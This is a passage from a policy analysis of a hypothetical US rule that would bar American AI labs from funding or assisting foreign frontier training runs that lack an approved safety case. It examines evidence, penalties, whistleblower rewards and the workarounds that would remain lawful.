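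A clause on assistance could do that if it named model access. It could require L to ask large customers whether they were using its models to plan or operate a training run above the threshold. BIS already has a similar rule for data centres. If a foreign operator can't or won't give enough information about its customers, the chip supplier is legally presumed to know of a forbidden use. L could check some answers against its own records. For example, repeated requests to diagnose faults across 100,000 accelerators would suggest that a customer is operating a large training run.

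N could avoid the question by buying access through a reseller, or by running a model with published weights on its own machines. L would know less about the final user if N went through a reseller, but L could require the reseller to ask its customers the same question. If N used published weights, L would have no sale to refuse, and the clause would deny N only the advantage of L's best model over the best one N could download.

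## How would breaches be found and punished, and which routes would stay lawful?

To show that L had breached the model clause by helping with N's training run, a regulator would need evidence on these points:

| What the regulator must show | Best evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The run exceeded 10^26 operations | Compute contract, invoices, training logs | N and the data centre |
| Nobody had approved a safety case for it | The regulator's own files | The regulator |
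| L paid for it | Bank transfers, accounts, loan papers | L and its bank |
| L's staff directed or assisted it | Calendars, messages, code repository logs, access records | L and N |
| L knew, or had reason to know, the size of the run and the lack of approval | Budget papers, emails, contract terms | L |

US investigators can order L and its American bank to produce their records, but they can't order N or a Norwegian data centre with no business in the United States to do so. To get those records, they would have to ask Canada and Norway for help with a case about conduct that is legal in both countries.

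### How large was the run?

A contract for 139 million accelerator-hours would be good evidence, since that is enough for 2×10^26 operations at the rate assumed earlier. But it wouldn't prove that N did a single large run. N could say it spent 60 percent of the hours on unrelated experiments and answering customers' queries, which would leave 8×10^25 operations for the run, below the threshold.

N's training logs could settle the question, because they record how many machines each job used and for how long. Electricity records would help less. If each accelerator needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 of them draw 140 megawatts. The local grid operator would know about a load of that size, but its records wouldn't show whether the machines were training a model or doing other computing. No US court seems to have had to decide in a public case how large a disputed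 training run was, so how well this evidence would hold up in court is conjecture.

### Proving a payment and proving advice

A payment of $280 million leaves records with the payer, the recipient and every bank in between. L's auditors would ask what it was for. If L sent the money through a Swiss foundation, investigators could follow L's transfer to the foundation and look for a matching payment from there to the data centre. They would still have to connect the money to the training run, but a compute contract that named N would normally do that.

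Suppose instead that a senior researcher at L phones N's head of training once a week, making eight calls over 58 days. L's calendar might show the calls but not their content, and the two might be old colleagues who talk every week anyway. If N's engineer types in a change that L's researcher suggested, the repository log records the engineer's name. Investigators could look for a pattern, such as a call every Tuesday and a change to the run every Wednesday, but N could answer that it holds its own planning meeting on Tuesdays.

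Access records are stronger evidence. If L's researcher signed in to N's cluster, the log would probably show when she did it and what she changed. Copied code can also be traced by its mistakes. If N's unpublished software contains the same odd bug as L's, N is unlikely to have written it independently. Spoken advice leaves no such evidence, so the regulator would usually need someone on the call to disclose what was said.

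### Rewards for informants

Sanctions law offers informants a share of the penalty. According to FinCEN's *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), a proposed rule from the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, an eligible informant receives 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects if the penalties in the case exceed $1 million. Statute sets the percentages and the rule would set the procedure, though FinCEN already accepts tips.

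An informant does not need to have seen the breach herself, so an office manager at N could report what a researcher had told her. Someone who took part in the breach might also come forward, although the proposal offers no immunity. Akin's *FinCEN Proposes Rule Implementing Treasury Whistleblower Incentives and Anti-Retaliation Protections* (2026) says that people who learn of a breach through compliance or audit work would generally have to wait 120 days before reporting it, and L's run could be over in 60 days.

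The whistleblower awards cover violations of four laws, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The present outbound rule is based on that Act, so tips about breaches of the rule qualify. The proposed Part 851 is based on the Defense Production Act, according to the Treasury Department, and that Act is not one of the four. Unless Congress adds it, people who report breaches of Part 851 would apparently get no award. Congress would also have to add any new law on training runs to the list.

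### Keeping records for ten years

US sanctions regulations require anyone who engages in a covered transaction to keep a "full and accurate record" of it (quoted in Greenberg Traurig, *US Treasury Extends Recordkeeping Requirement for Economic Sanctions Compliance to 10 Years*, 2025). OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) raised the retention period from five years to ten, effective March 2025, to match the time limit for bringing a case, which Congress had doubled the year before. Part 851 would also require records to be kept for ten years.

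One commenter told OFAC that European money-laundering rules require banks to delete some customer records after five years. OFAC kept the ten-year period, but said it takes such conflicts into account when it assesses a violation. If a European bank had handled N's payments, it might have deleted the records by the sixth year.

A duty to keep records of a "transaction" would cover the compute contract for a training run but might not cover the logs. L's researcher might not think of a phone call as a transaction. A drafter could require US persons to keep a dated note of any technical help they give to a foreign developer planning a run above the threshold. People who meant to break the rule wouldn't write the note, but it would be easier to prove that the note was missing than to prove what was said on the call.

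### The penalty for paying

Suppose that Congress gave the model clause the same penalties as the proposed Part 851. The civil maximum there is the greater of an inflation-adjusted $250,000 and twice the value of the transaction, according to the National Law Review (2026). For L's compute contract it would be

2 × $280 million = $560 million.

With the contract itself, the run would then have cost L $840 million.

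The adjusted figure is still the $377,700 that applied to Amidi. It would normally have risen in January 2026, but Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* reports that the White House budget office told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had left the United States without a consumer price figure for October 2025. The maximum penalty can be higher than this figure but not lower, though a regulator may always impose less than the maximum.

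Actual penalties can be far below the maximum. Cameron paid about 6 percent of its maximum for approving the Russian contracts, while Amidi paid a little over half of its maximum for its missing notice. The same shares of $560 million would be roughly $35 million and $300 million.

Whether such sums would deter L depends on what it gains and how likely it is to pay. If L cares only about money, a penalty *F* with probability *p* deters it when

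*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *G* is L's gain from avoiding the safety case. Suppose the gain is $100 million. A penalty of $560 million would deter L if the chance of having to pay it was above 18 percent. A penalty of $35 million would not deter L even if it was certain. And if L expected to earn a billion dollars by releasing the model six months early, even the maximum would be too low.

### The penalty for free weights and advice

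If L gives N the weights of its earlier model for free, the value of the transaction is open to dispute. L would say the value is zero because no money changed hands, so the maximum penalty is $377,700. The regulator could instead point to the $125 million of computation that the weights save N, which would make the maximum twice that, or $250 million.

OFAC's enforcement guidelines would give the regulator some support, because they generally value exported technology at what it is worth in the United States. A drafter could avoid the dispute by setting the value of weights at the market price of the computation needed to reproduce them.

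Advice is a harder case for the regulator. An hour of a senior researcher's time might be worth $1,000, so the maximum penalty would be the floor of $377,700 per violation. If each of the eight calls counted as a separate violation, the maximum would total about $3 million. If they counted as one, it would stay at $377,700, too little for an informant to earn an award under the $1 million rule. A drafter could exempt technical help from that rule, since that is where the regulator most needs informants.

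### Prison and court orders

A wilful sanctions violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, according to the regulation reproduced on CustomsMobile. Federal law also allows a criminal fine of twice the gain from an offence, so a company can owe much more.

The Treasury dropped criminal penalties from the proposed Part 851. The section of the COINS Act behind the proposal provides for civil penalties, forced sales of prohibited investments and court orders (PolicyRisk's *§4587 Penalties* (2026)). It also prohibits conspiring to violate the rules or causing a violation. But Congress attached criminal penalties to the president's separate power under the same Act to ban investment in certain Chinese defence and surveillance companies (CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries* (2025)).

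A civil penalty of $560 million may matter more to L than a conviction. The threat of prison matters more to its researchers than a fine, because L could reimburse the fine. But prosecutors would have to prove that a researcher acted wilfully, often with little evidence of what she said.

A regulator can undo an investment by ordering the investor to sell it, but it can't undo a training run. It could order L to delete its copy of the model, but N would still have its own. The Federal Trade Commission issued a similar order in 2021, when it required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos.

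### A spin-out with foreign money

The model clause does not stop L's staff from leaving. Suppose ten researchers who hold temporary visas resign, move to Vancouver and found a company with money from Norwegian and Emirati investors. They rent machines from a foreign data centre. No US person helps them, so nobody breaches the clause. California generally doesn't enforce agreements not to compete, although L's confidentiality agreements would still protect its code and trade secrets. American colleagues could join only if they stopped being US persons, as AMEC's chairman did.

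Mistral followed part of this route. Three French researchers left the Paris labs of Google DeepMind and Meta and founded it in 2023. But the Californian investor Lightspeed led its first funding round, of €105 million, and under the model clause Lightspeed could not knowingly have financed a run above the threshold. Foreign money is available on the scale needed. In 2025 the Dutch toolmaker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, about five times the cost of L's run, though Mistral had by then been selling models for well over a year. It is uncertain whether a new team could raise $280 million for a single run without any American money.

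L might also arrange sham resignations, promising to rehire the team, or to buy their company if the run succeeded. Such a promise can be worth as much as cash because investors will lend against it. A regulator would look for these side agreements and for discussions between L and the investors before the researchers resigned. Shares in L that the founders had already earned would be weak evidence, since former employees commonly keep them.

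### Open weights and state-funded teams

N could start from weights that someone else has published. Starting from DeepSeek-R1, which took an estimated 4×10^24 operations to train, would save 2 percent of the planned run, or less than $6 million. A larger published model would save more.

The model clause is flawed because it adds together all runs that contribute to the same model. If someone published a model trained with 1.5×10^26 operations, an American who spent an afternoon helping a foreign friend adapt it could count as assisting a run above the threshold. A drafter should exempt small additions to published models.

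A foreign state can pay for a team that needs no American investor. Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which in 2023 released Falcon 180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The usual estimate gives

6 × 1.8×10^11 × 3.5×10^12 ≈ 3.8×10^24 operations,

about a twenty-sixth of the threshold. The institute trained the model on Amazon's cloud, so at a larger scale the clause would have bound its supplier. The institute could then have looked for a foreign data centre, and from that point only controls on chips would have slowed it down. Fines are also a weak threat against a team that a government owns.

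### Buying the trained model back

Under the model clause, L could still wait and buy the finished model it wants, because the purchase would not help with the training run that produced it.

Whether L has assisted the run depends on when it commits to buying the model. If L signs a contract in March to buy the model for $300 million, and N uses that contract to borrow the money for the run in April, L has in effect guaranteed the loan. If N trains the model at its own risk and L makes an offer in October, L has not assisted the run. An unwritten understanding falls between these cases. N may guess that L will be interested, and L's chief executive may have told a conference that she would buy a good model from anyone. The guess alone shouldn't be a breach, but a private conversation about price before the run started would be strong evidence of one.

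A ban on buying or using models from unapproved runs would remove most of L's motive. L could not put N's model in its American products, so it would have little reason to lend N $280 million. L might still own a minority stake in N and profit from its sales in Europe. It could also learn from N which methods had worked, or train its own smaller model on the answers N's model gave, unless the ban covered those uses too.

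A drafter might accidentally copy the COINS Act's import exception, which bars sanctions on the importation of goods but defines goods to exclude "technical data". Weights look more like data than goods, so the exception would probably not protect L, but naming weights explicitly would be safer.

Honest buyers pose a harder problem. A hospital in Ohio that licenses translation software does not know how many operations were used to train the model inside it, and could not find out by testing the model. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) reports that the Treasury recently gave a similar reason for dropping its own computing thresholds, writing that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient" to identify advanced models. The hospital could owe a penalty under strict liability even if it licensed the software in good faith. Under a "reason to know" standard,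 it would need a written assurance from the seller, who might have to get one from N.

A narrower ban could cover only companies that develop large models or sell products built on them. Part 851 has a comparable rule for which foreign companies count as AI developers. It includes those that extend another firm's model, but not those that use an off-the-shelf system internally for non-commercial purposes. A similar rule for American buyers would bar L but not the hospital, if the translation software was only for the hospital's own staff. The software's American seller would have to check the model.

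Disclosure would be a lighter burden. Holland & Knight mentions reports that the Trump administration is considering requiring US companies to disclose publicly which Chinese models they use. Under a similar duty for models from unapproved runs, the regulator would learn that L was using N's model and could investigate how L got it. But the motive would remain, because L could still use the model as long as it reported doing so.

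Alternatively, the law could let anyone use the model once its developer had an approved safety case. That would treat N like an American lab and give honest buyers a list of approved models to check. But it would apply to every large foreign model sold in the United States, and foreign governments would probably see it as a trade barrier.

### Is the clause futile?

Critics could say that if L can't fund N, a spin-out or a foreign state may train an equally dangerous model, and L may buy it afterwards. The clause could even make the run less safe, because L could no longer use its funding to insist on tests. The Conoco case partly supports the critics, since the French company Total soon took Conoco's place in Iran.

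The lawful routes left to L are much worse for it than paying N. L could not choose the model's design, stop the training run or dismiss the people in charge. In a spin-out, its best researchers would become competitors. Former employees would also take what they remember of L's secrets to their new companies.

The loss of capital is a weaker part of the reply. Suppose 40 percent of such runs produce a model worth buying. Investors who pay $280 million a run then need about $700 million per success to break even, so L would have to pay at least that. But L would also have spent $700 million per success, on average, if it had funded the runs itself. The difference is that L would then have owned the model, whereas N can sell it to the highest bidder.

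The evidence for the reply is indirect. Schlumberger and Cameron showed that companies value control when they kept spending and contract decisions in Texas despite the legal risk. But no lab has yet had to choose between a safety case and an offshore run under these rules, so nobody knows how many would give up control of a model to avoid a safety case. The critics' argument depends on whether another team would have trained the model without L's money, which is also unknown. Total wanted the Iranian oil fields for itself, but if N was planning the run only because L had offered to pay, a ban on the payment would stop it.
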